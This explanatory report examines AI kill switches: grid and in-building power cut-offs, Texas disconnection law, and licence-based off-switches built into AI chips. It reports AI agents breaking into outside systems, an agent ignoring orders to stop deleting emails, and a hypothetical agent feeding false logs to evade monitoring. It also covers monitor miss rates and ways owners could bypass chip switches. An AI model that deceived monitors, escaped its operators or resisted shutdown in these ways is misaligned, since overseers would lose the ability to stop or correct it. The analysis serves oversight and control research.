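# Kill switches and power cut-offs: can governments and the public physically restrain AI developers and owners?

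## What a physical off-switch for AI is, and whom it is meant to restrain

A kill switch for artificial intelligence is any means, prepared in advance, of stopping an AI system quickly. Some are software, such as a command that ends a program or locks it out of its accounts. Others are physical safeguards, which act on hardware, buildings or electricity rather than on the model's training or instructions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups both kinds with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous.

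*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that there is no red button for shutting down powerful AI systems, because they run across many computers at once. Many people assume that such a switch exists, and the article quotes President Trump's remark that we "always have something to stop them". A factory has one big switch for all its machines, as Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), but for AI the switch is still mostly an aspiration.

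Interest in off-switches grew in the summer of 2026, after news that AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) from two leading developers had broken into other organisations' computers. By September, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. A bill before Congress would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down.

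### What a model needs in order to run

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. AI chips, processors made for this work, run the model by doing arithmetic with those numbers for every word of an answer. These chips usually sit by the thousand in a data centre, where network cables join them to one another and to the outside world. The chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so without cooling they soon have to slow down or stop. Cutting the electricity ends the computation, whereas cutting the outside cables lets it continue but stops data from entering or leaving the building, which may be enough.

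Training a model takes far more hardware than serving it (running the finished model to answer requests or act as an agent). Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that the sites able to run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to train it. Closing the large campus where a model was trained would not stop a copy running in an ordinary data centre in another state.

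The parts usually belong to several firms. The developer has the model, while a cloud company may own the chips, or a finance company may own them and lease them out. A data-centre operator runs the building and its cooling, and in a colocation centre it rents space to many unrelated tenants. Carriers and internet exchanges handle the traffic. A utility delivers the electricity, with on-site batteries and generators as backup. Each of these firms is a possible switch holder, meaning a person or body able to operate a given safeguard.

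Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on hardware controlled by several other companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus, which records an agreement to supply Anthropic with capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month. The news site Forkast describes a special-purpose company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and lists Amazon and Microsoft's Azure cloud among Anthropic's other sources of computing capacity. If SpaceX switched off its clusters, Claude would presumably keep running on other companies' machines, and a government that wanted to stop it through the hardware would have to shut off all of those machines too.

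When a developer rents its data centre, a government also benefits, because the landlord can obey an order that the developer is fighting. This advantage may shrink as developers build their own data centres, which have no landlord. Anthropic's share prospectus includes plans for data centres of its own, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### A refusing owner, a misuser and an escaped system

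People use the term "kill switch" for three purposes: stopping a company or owner who refuses to stop, stopping an outsider who is misusing a model, and stopping a system that has escaped its operators. Specialists call the last case loss of control, meaning that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system.

When someone misuses an AI model, the developer and the government normally both want to stop them. The developer can close the account, block the internet address or refuse the requests without cutting the power. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The misuser may own the machine running the model, in which case someone has to find it.

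The incidents of 2026 are mild examples of escape. The office of Rep. Lieu, who sponsors the kill-switch bill, distinguishes two kinds. In the first, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In the second, Anthropic's Claude models had internet access that an outside vendor should not have given them, and got into the systems of three companies. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that local measures could be enough for incidents like these: "You literally unplug a cable." But he thought doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible.

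An owner who refuses to shut down an AI is a different sort of opponent from a runaway program. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdowns because, in the latter two cases, there is an owner whom the authorities can order to act. They can also order a company that won't stop, which, unlike a runaway program, has an address, directors, bank accounts and employees who want to avoid prison. But the company can openly contest the order, hiring lawyers to argue that it is unlawful, and has the money to keep arguing for years. If it has a power plant at the data centre (on-site generation), it may not even need the utility that a government would ask to cut the power.

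Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department gives some idea of the legal part, although it concerned military purchasing and nobody tried to shut anything down. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted the models for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. The department had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic went to two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, by two votes to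 one. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

A developer fought the Pentagon roughly to a draw over a $200 million contract, which is less than the SpaceX agreement costs in a week. An order to stop operating altogether would threaten a developer's whole business, so there is little reason to expect a milder response. In this case the company was the side that wanted limits on the use of AI, so an owner who refuses a government's demand is not always in the wrong.

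### Turing and Wiener on turning the machine off

The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned the power switch in passing in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Near the end, he discussed irrational reasons people dislike the idea of a thinking machine, including wounded pride. Even if we kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing didn't ask whether the switch would work or who would hold it. He thought the danger from thinking machines was remote, but likely to arrive within a thousand years if it came at all.

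Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), asked whether an off-switch would work. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines act so much faster than people that we may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. A working switch could then be useless, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but provide no feedback about the body's position, so the patient falls over.

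Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time but saw the need too late. Wiener added that the same problem arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales. Courts and computers differ in this way.

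### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Governments and companies today have a series of partial switches, controlled by different parties. Colgan and colleagues arrange them as a sequence of six responses to an AI system out of control. Cutting the electricity supply comes last because it is the costliest and least precise. Their analysis covers only the United States.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it can fail |
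|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the model | The system conceals its activity, or no human is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; cancelling the system's credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
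| 4 | Shutting down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms have to act, one missed path can spoil the result, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Grid disconnection: cutting the site off from the public electricity network | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

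Every later step depends on somebody noticing the problem, and the evidence on that is not reassuring. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight of the 40 every time. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is somewhat encouraging, but OpenAI overhauled its response system after the break-in, and an attack it has already studied is easier to catch than a new one.

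Colgan and colleagues describe four ways in which the earlier steps could fail and leave cutting the power as the only option. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people may not agree in time that control has been lost. Multiplying four small probabilities would be a mistake, because a capable system could produce all four failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise give the order.

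Colgan and colleagues give a deliberately undramatic example. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation centre. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so monitoring turns up nothing. Nobody has a complete list of the credentials it has created, so cancelling them fails too. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted agent and can't shut it down. But the hardware is in a known building, which makes this the kind of case where a power cut would be most useful. They concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

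Most of the first three steps on the ladder depend on the developer, which does much of the monitoring, cancels the credentials and shuts down the model. If the developer refuses, the government has to start with the building, unless the developer rents from a cloud provider that is prepared to disconnect it. If the developer also owns the building, it is the "unwilling operator" in the table. However, a large data centre is hard to move, so it will still be there when any legal proceedings end.

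Work by Feldgoise and colleagues suggests that physical measures are not always crude. They place kill switches at several levels, from hardware and infrastructure up to communications and software. Each level has its own "intervention owners", who need not be the people who built or own the technology. Interventions at each level can be narrow or blunt. For example, a network operator can block a single address or sever a great many connections, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the entire site.

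Software off-switches have the same range. At the narrow end, a user stops a single agent. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, had her own agent begin deleting her emails in bulk. It ignored repeated instructions to stop until she did the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, which is surely more drastic than disconnecting one chip.

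A broader switch does more collateral damage, so whoever gives the order has to match the switch to the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues list what that person would need to know: the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. An official who waits until the incident to find those contacts will probably be too late. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School made a similar point about companies to Hall, saying they cannot operate a kill switch unless they have decided beforehand how they will respond.

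### Four tests

Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers want kill switches even though it is unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A safeguard can address one of these concerns but not another. A physical safeguard has to pass four tests, and failing any one of them can make it useless or even harmful.

1. Does it stop the machines? A switch that works on one building may do little about a model with copies in ten, or about a building with its own electricity.
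2. Can somebody lawfully order it in time? Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could at present cut an escaped system's power both swiftly and within the law.
3. Will people use it, and keep it in working order? Vermeer's view is that the incentives run against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown costs money and helps competitors.
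4. Are its holders trustworthy? Anyone who can switch off a dangerous developer can also switch off a harmless one, or threaten to, in order to win an argument about something else.

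## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

A data centre that loses grid power usually keeps running on its batteries and generators, so the chips may run for days after somebody opens a switch between the grid and this backup equipment. Opening a switch between the backup equipment and the chips stops the computation at once.

### From the transmission line to the chip

A large data centre usually gets its electricity from a high-voltage transmission line. The transmission company can open the line's circuit breakers from a control room, and automatic protection opens them within about a twentieth of a second of a short circuit. Large customers often have at least two lines so that they keep power if one fails, and anyone deliberately cutting the power would then have to disconnect every line.

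The power lines end at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. A big campus may have a substation to itself, and the utility can then disconnect it without cutting power to its neighbours. A smaller colocation centre may share a substation, or even a cable, with homes, shops and a hospital.

Inside the fence, the current reaches the switchgear, the cabinets that hold the building's main breakers. The data-centre operator normally owns the equipment from this point on, and the utility has no control over it. The generators also connect here, and a transfer switch moves the building over to them when grid power fails.

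The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery with electronics that take over as soon as the incoming voltage falters. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes two common layouts in its *Incident Review*. Each UPS supports 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) of equipment in a centralised layout, while a decentralised layout has thousands of units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks beside the computers. After the UPS, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators next to each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

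| Point on the path | Who can open it | How fast | What goes dark | Do the chips stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | Transmission company | Seconds from a control room | Any customer without a second line | No, backup takes over |
| Substation | Utility, or the site owner if it is private | Seconds | The site and any neighbours on the same equipment | No |
| Main switchgear | Data-centre operator | Seconds | Grid supply to one building | No, unless the generators are off too |
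| Generators | Data-centre operator | Seconds | Backup supply | Yes, within minutes, if the grid supply is also off |
| Output of a central UPS | Data-centre operator | At once | A block of 2 to 5 MW | Yes |
| Row or rack breaker | Operator, sometimes a tenant | At once | One row or rack | Yes, after a few minutes if the racks have their own batteries |
| Single server | Operator or tenant, by remote command | Seconds | One server | Yes, until a person or program turns it on again |

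A utility can operate only the equipment at the top of this table. Everything that reliably stops the chips is inside the building, so a government that wants to use it needs either the cooperation of the operator's staff or a way in.

### How the backup takes over

Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes the handover to backup power in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. An electronic switch operates within a fraction of one alternating-current cycle. The batteries begin supplying the load, a signal goes out to start the generators, and "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction." According to NERC, the batteries cover brief disturbances or, in a full outage, the time it takes to start a generator. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps turning long enough to start a diesel engine.

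Engineers set this equipment to react to very small dips in voltage. As Savalia explains, switching to the battery does no harm, while a rack losing power is a disaster for the customer. A UPS responds to a loss of voltage in the same way whether lightning or a government order caused it. Reliability engineers have therefore spent decades protecting data centres against the same loss of power that a deliberate grid disconnection would cause.

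The most reliable data centres are also the hardest to switch off. According to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates the whole system, including power, cooling and AI hardware. A rack in such a building typically has two electricity supplies, so opening the breaker on one shifts the load to the other.

### Northern Virginia in 2024 and 2026

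Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop", partly because data centres kept running on backup power when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The best-documented events of this kind happened in July 2024 and July 2026 in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres.

The 2024 event began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July, when a lightning arrestor (a device that protects a line from voltage surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, as it normally does after a fault, and caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and reduced the local voltage to 25% to 40% of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, and NERC found that all of it came from data centres.

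Most of that demand, about 1,260 MW, left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Many of the data centres had controls that count disturbances. These typically move the site to backup power after three within a minute and keep it there until somebody switches it back by hand.

The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the largest US grid, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup, which raised the grid's voltage and caused others drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect too. Demand across the PJM system fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%, and experts told Reuters that the disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). PJM also lists an event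 of about 1,500 MW in February 2025.

These events are strong evidence that backup systems take over reliably, even when those across a whole region must do so at once. They are weaker evidence about a deliberate cut, because nobody was trying to stop the data centres. In 2024 the data centres' own controls, rather than the utility's equipment, disconnected them from the grid, and it remained available for them to reconnect. The owners could also order more diesel if they needed it, which a company defying the government might find harder.

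Regulators now want data centres to stay on the grid through short dips. Texas brought in such rules on 1 August 2026, and PJM expects national requirements in 2027. These rules won't make a grid disconnection more effective, since a site that rides through a dip of a few milliseconds will still switch to backup when the voltage stays at zero. But they may help whoever has to plan a shutdown. Savalia notes that NERC, in an alert issued in May, asked grid planners to collect each site's UPS settings and models of its protective devices. NERC's draft registration criteria would cover many sites with connections of only 20 MW. Authorities have had little of this information until now.

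### Texas can order data centres off the grid

Some governments already have the power to disconnect large electricity users, though to protect the grid rather than to restrain AI developers. When a grid runs short of electricity, its operator can order utilities to cut off some customers to prevent the whole system from collapsing, which engineers call firm load shed. Texas extended this to data centres with Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes the law as one of the first attempts by a state to manage such large users directly.

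The law's connection standards apply to sites of 75 MW and above, unless the state's utility commission picks a lower threshold, according to McGuireWoods' *Texas Senate Bill 6 Significantly Expands Regulatory Oversight Over Large Loads*. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that the duty to accept disconnection instead covers all non-critical customers who take power at transmission voltage, but only if they connected after 31 December 2025. These customers must install equipment that makes the disconnection possible, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill.

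Perkins Coie, another law firm, says remote disconnection is "no longer theoretical". The law goes further for data centres that share a site with a power plant. Pillsbury describes a mandatory "kill switch" that lets the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, isolate these sites in an emergency. In July 2026 the state approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it can cut its demand rapidly in a grid emergency (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

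A remote-controlled switch on AI data centres, held by a public-interest body, is not what people who want a kill switch are asking for, because a data centre with backup generators can obey the law and keep computing. A separate clause of Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* covers sites whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand without exporting power to the grid. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility require such a site either to start its generators or to reduce its load. A data centre that starts its generators has complied in full, and its chips keep working throughout.

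This makes sense for the grid because if a 100 MW site moves to diesel, ERCOT has 100 MW more for everybody else, just as if the site had shut down. The federal government has taken the same approach. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their backup generators during a July 2026 heatwave. Officials wanted to leave more power for air conditioning and had no objection to the computing.

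The trigger for ERCOT's emergency powers is also wrong for AI. The powers apply only during an electricity shortage, whereas an AI system could get out of control when power is plentiful. The section "Who may lawfully order a shutdown" covers whether any other law would apply in that case. The Texas equipment could still help an official with the right authority by cutting a data centre's grid supply, but it would not shut off the generators.

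### Data centres with their own power plants

Backup generators run for hours or days, but a growing number of developers plan to produce their own electricity all the time. *Big Tech Loved Green Energy*, an opinion piece in The Daily Signal, gives the most recent overall figure. It puts projects with their own power at about a quarter of the data-centre capacity under development, or roughly 90 gigawatts across 59 projects. That is an average of about 1.5 gigawatts per project, as much as one or two large nuclear reactors produce.

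The 90-gigawatt figure is probably far too high as a forecast. If it is a quarter of the total, developers have about 360 gigawatts in development, and much of that will never be built. The American Security Project estimates that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) also reports that investors have little insight into how reliable big off-grid sites will be, and that more high-profile problems could leave the industry more dependent on the grid than many AI companies hope.

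Individual projects are nonetheless very large. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) describes 4 gigawatts of gas generators for one campus, more power than the city of Austin uses. It also describes a planned complex in Texas with four reactors and three gas plants.

The effect of a grid cut on a data centre with its own power plant depends on the type of plant. A data centre beside a wind farm needs the grid in calm weather, so disconnecting it would eventually disrupt its work. A gas plant that can run in isolation would keep supplying power, but its gas normally arrives through a pipeline, so the government could intervene by getting the pipeline company to close a valve. A reactor runs for well over a year on one load of fuel, so stopping the chips there would require someone to shut down the reactor or open a breaker between it and the computers.

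### A 100 MW site loses its supply

Suppose that a data centre draws 100 MW in total, including cooling, and that its utility disconnects it at noon on a Monday. Its batteries can carry the full load for five minutes, and its diesel generators take over the full load within one minute. The generators burn 270 litres of diesel per megawatt-hour, and the tanks hold 1.3 million litres, about half an Olympic swimming pool. These figures are round assumptions for illustration, and tank sizes in particular vary a great deal between sites.

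The generators burn 100 × 270 = 27,000 litres an hour. The fuel lasts 1,300,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 48 hours, so the chips stop at around noon on Wednesday. If fuel deliveries continue, the chips keep running. A road tanker carries about 34,000 litres, so the site would need one about every 75 minutes, or 19 a day. Police could turn the tankers back at the gate, but they would then be blockading the site as well as cutting its power.

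An owner who expects a siege can also stretch the fuel by shutting down 90% of the site and serving a model on the remaining 10 MW. The same tanks would then last about 480 hours, or 20 days.

Opening breakers inside the building is much faster. If the site uses central UPS units of 2 to 5 MW, the sizes that NERC gives, it has 20 to 50 of them. Each block of computers goes off as soon as someone opens the breaker at its UPS output. At two minutes per breaker, one person would take 40 to 100 minutes, and a team of five would take 8 to 20 minutes. Duplicate supplies could double these times.

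If the batteries are in the racks, the site would have roughly 25,000 to 33,000 of them, too many to disconnect one by one. The team would instead open the breakers that feed the rows, cutting off both grid and generator power, and wait for the batteries to run down.

| Action at noon on Monday | When the chips stop |
|---|---|
| Utility cuts the grid supply, and fuel deliveries continue | No fixed limit |
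| Utility cuts the grid supply, and the owner runs only 10 MW without refuelling | After about 20 days |
| Utility cuts the grid supply, and the owner runs all 100 MW without refuelling | Around noon on Wednesday |
| Utility cuts the grid supply, and staff lock off the generators | About 12:05 on Monday |
| Five people open the breakers at the UPS outputs | Between 12:08 and 12:20 on Monday, starting immediately |

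Even a few minutes may be too long if the system can use the time to send data or instructions elsewhere. So it would be sensible to disconnect the building's outside network cables before anyone switches off the breakers.

### What else stops

Cutting off a data centre suddenly disturbs the grid. Demand falls while generation stays the same, so frequency and voltage rise, and large swings can damage equipment or trigger further disconnections. But in July 2026 PJM lost 38 times as much demand as the 100 MW site in the example uses, and brought supply and demand back within its required limits in nine minutes. Disconnecting one such site is therefore a minor concern. Disconnecting every large data centre in Northern Virginia at the same instant would be a serious one, and grid operators would want warning so that they could reduce generation in step. They would also want warning before power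 was restored, because NERC points out that large loads returning all at once cause trouble too.

A more serious problem is that cutting the power also cuts off the data centre's other customers. A cloud company may run a bank's payments and a dangerous agent in the same hall. A hospital's own generators don't help if its patient records are on a computer that has lost power somewhere else. The American Security Project reports that more than 440 uses of AI in the US public sector are "high-impact", meaning that their output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. It also finds that AI agents are used in emergency response, banking and health care.

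Some of these users would barely notice, because their providers keep copies running elsewhere, but others would lose service. An official deciding whether to cut the power would need to know which users would be affected, and cloud companies and their customers currently hold most of that information.

The American Security Project wants the government to treat "continuity of compute" as a matter of national security, with more power generation, more redundancy and more spare data centres. This is reasonable given how much already depends on data centres, but it conflicts directly with being able to switch them off. An extra generator that keeps a hospital's records available during a storm would also keep everything else in the building running if a government cut the power.

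### A lockable cut-off below the generators

Firefighters have already shut down a working data centre, generators included. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to the American Security Project. Amazon said that the fire department had shut off power to one of its data centres in the Emirates, and to the generators there, after what it called only "objects" hit the site and started a fire, 404 Media reported in *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* puts the impact at about 4:30 p.m. local time and reports that Amazon was still waiting at 9:41 p.m. for permission to turn the power back on.

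The firefighters didn't need to know what the computers were doing or to win an argument about AI, but they did need to be in the building. An owner whose data centre is on fire has good reason to let firefighters in, but an owner resisting a shutdown order has no reason to admit the people enforcing it.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. One practical improvement would be to install a cut-off on every supply that feeds the chips, downstream of where the generators and batteries connect. Cooling pumps, fire alarms, lights and door locks would stay on separate circuits, so that a shutdown doesn't endanger the staff or ruin the equipment. With a separate cut-off for each block or tenant, an official could stop one customer's machines without shutting down those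 of a neighbouring tenant, such as a bank.

The lock is there to stop anyone from turning the power straight back on. Factories have used the same method for decades. Before climbing into a machine, a worker switches off its breaker and padlocks it, and nobody can restart the machine until that worker removes the lock. An inspector could do the same in a data centre, where most of the breakers already exist because electricians need them for maintenance. The inspector would still need the lock, an accurate drawing of what each breaker feeds, and a right of entry.

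The cut-off should also work without a network connection, or an AI system that had taken over the building's controls could disable it. Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, sensibly suggests simple mechanical breakers with no link to the internet. But Rosenfeld wants them to trip automatically and to cut power to the internet as well as to AI, so a false alarm would itself be a disaster. A breaker that somebody has to open by hand seems much safer.

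Data-centre engineers will dislike even the modest version, with some reason. They try to remove any single part whose failure could bring down a site, and this proposal adds one. It would also be an obvious target for a saboteur. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. Splitting the cut-off into 20 or 50 separate locks reduces the damage one person can do, but makes the shutdown slower.

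Senate Bill 6 requires new customers to install disconnection equipment before they can use the Texas grid. A state could use it as a legal model for requiring a cut-off below the generators, though it might be reluctant to. In September 2026 the Texas utility commission weakened the connection standards it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A condition on grid connections would also miss sites that never connect, so the state would have to attach the requirement to something else they need, perhaps a building permit or the permit for their gas turbines.

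An owner determined to keep the data centre running could still bypass the lock with a cable. Besides checking that the breakers still open, inspectors would have to compare the wiring with the drawings before the site starts operating and after every renovation.

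## Off-switches built into AI chips

A breaker inside a data centre stops the chips at once, but somebody has to reach it. Nobody would need the right to enter the building to use a switch inside each AI chip, and the switch would work just as well if the building ran on diesel or its own reactor. But the owner has physical possession of the chip and controls every cable connected to it, so the designer has to assume that the owner will try to bypass the switch.

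### Why a permission is stronger than a stop command

The obvious design is a chip that shuts down when it receives a coded command. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton thesis (Forzani, 2026), describes a version in which a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message. A circuit on the chip checks the message against a stored secret key, then disables or slows the processor. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a microsecond on a data-centre chip, and the circuit occupies less than a millionth of the chip's area. The AI model cannot reach the circuit through software, so the switch might work well against a system that has escaped its operators' control, if the chip's owner is trying to help stop it.

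An owner who refuses to stop can defeat the off-switch much more easily, by filtering out the shutdown command or unplugging the cable that carries it. Forzani tried hiding the command in ordinary sentences that the AI model would process along with its other input, but found that statistical analysis of the text could detect those sentences.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that no stop signal is reliable, because the owner ultimately decides what information reaches the chip. They propose using an operating licence instead, a time-limited cryptographic permission without which the chip stops or slows down. An authority could then stop or slow the chip by withholding the next licence. An owner who disconnects the chip from the network would not avoid this, because the chip would no longer receive new licences.

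Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding for the train to move. It also suits chips that can't receive a stop command, because their licences would still run out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that a chip may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

Petrie and colleagues describe a licence that a chip's owner needs only for risky work, such as a very large training run, and that an authority grants after an audit. If the chip instead needs a licence for every use, the licence amounts to a remote off-switch.

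### One renewal, step by step

The renewal relies on a digital signature. The authority keeps a private key secret, and the chip contains the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. In Petrie's design, a renewal works as follows.

1. A circuit on the chip generates a fresh random number, 128 bits long, called a nonce.
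2. The owner passes this number to the authority, normally over the internet but if necessary on a storage device that somebody carries by hand.
3. The authority decides whether the owner may continue. If so, it signs the number with its private key, and the result is the licence.
4. The owner returns the licence to the chip.
5. The circuit uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that it belongs to the number just issued.
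6. If both are true, the circuit adds a fixed amount to a stored usage allowance. The allowance falls as the chip works, and at zero the circuit stops the part of the chip that it controls.

The owner carries the messages in both directions but gains nothing by altering them, because an altered licence fails the check. The random number stops the owner from saving an old licence and using it again. Suppose a million chips each have 10,000 of these circuits, and each circuit renews its licence twice a day for five years. That makes about 36 trillion old licences, and the chance that a new random number matches the number in any of them is about 1 in 10 trillion trillion. The chip also holds no secret to steal, since the public key, which the factory builds permanently into the circuit, can't be used to make licences.

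The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that loses power needs a new licence before it can work again. Once the authority has refused a renewal, cutting the chips' power for a few seconds at the building's breaker would stop them as effectively as locking the breaker open. But a lawful owner whose data centre had a blackout that outlasted its backup power would need new licences for all of its chips at once, possibly while its internet connection was also down.

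### Thousands of locks on one chip

The quickest way to introduce licences would be through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, using security features that some chips already have. Petrie proposed this in earlier work but warns that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip could attack a single weak point. The embedded design spreads licence checks across thousands of circuits called security blocks. Each block handles its own licence renewal and controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing. If blocks stop, the chip produces wrong results or none at all.

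The attacker has to bypass block after block without damaging the chip, whereas someone attacking a computer system usually has to succeed only once. Suppose, for illustration, that each bypass has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact. The chance of getting through all 10,000 blocks is then 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Even if bypassing half the blocks were enough, the chance would be about 1 in 150. The attacker would then have to start again on the next chip, and Petrie aims only to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

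This calculation holds only if the blocks fail independently. A mistake in their common design, or a stolen signing key, would defeat all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests putting several kinds of block on the same chip, with different cryptography and in some cases none. A block without cryptography would store a long list of secret bits shared with the authority, and a licence would have to contain the bits the block specified.

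The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million. That is about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add defences against attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. The doubt is reasonable, because such defences take up a lot of space in bank cards and payment terminals. But even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 5% of an H100. A chipmaker would notice the loss of that much space, but could reduce it by using fewer blocks.

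The random numbers also have to leave the chip. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, which matches a chip with several hundred blocks; one with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. An ordinary data centre could easily send either amount. But a site deliberately kept off the internet would regularly have to send out data that looks like noise, and a security officer may worry that other information is hidden in it.

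Petrie and colleagues propose a different layout, with the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure beside a "guarantee processor" that monitors all the data going in and out. If somebody breaks the seal, the device wipes its secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this layout would slow the chip down.

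### Licences that count operations

In the embedded design, a licence allows a set number of operations, and the count falls by one each time a block authorises an operation. An expiry date would be easier to evade, because a chip normally gets the date from the computer around it, which the owner controls.

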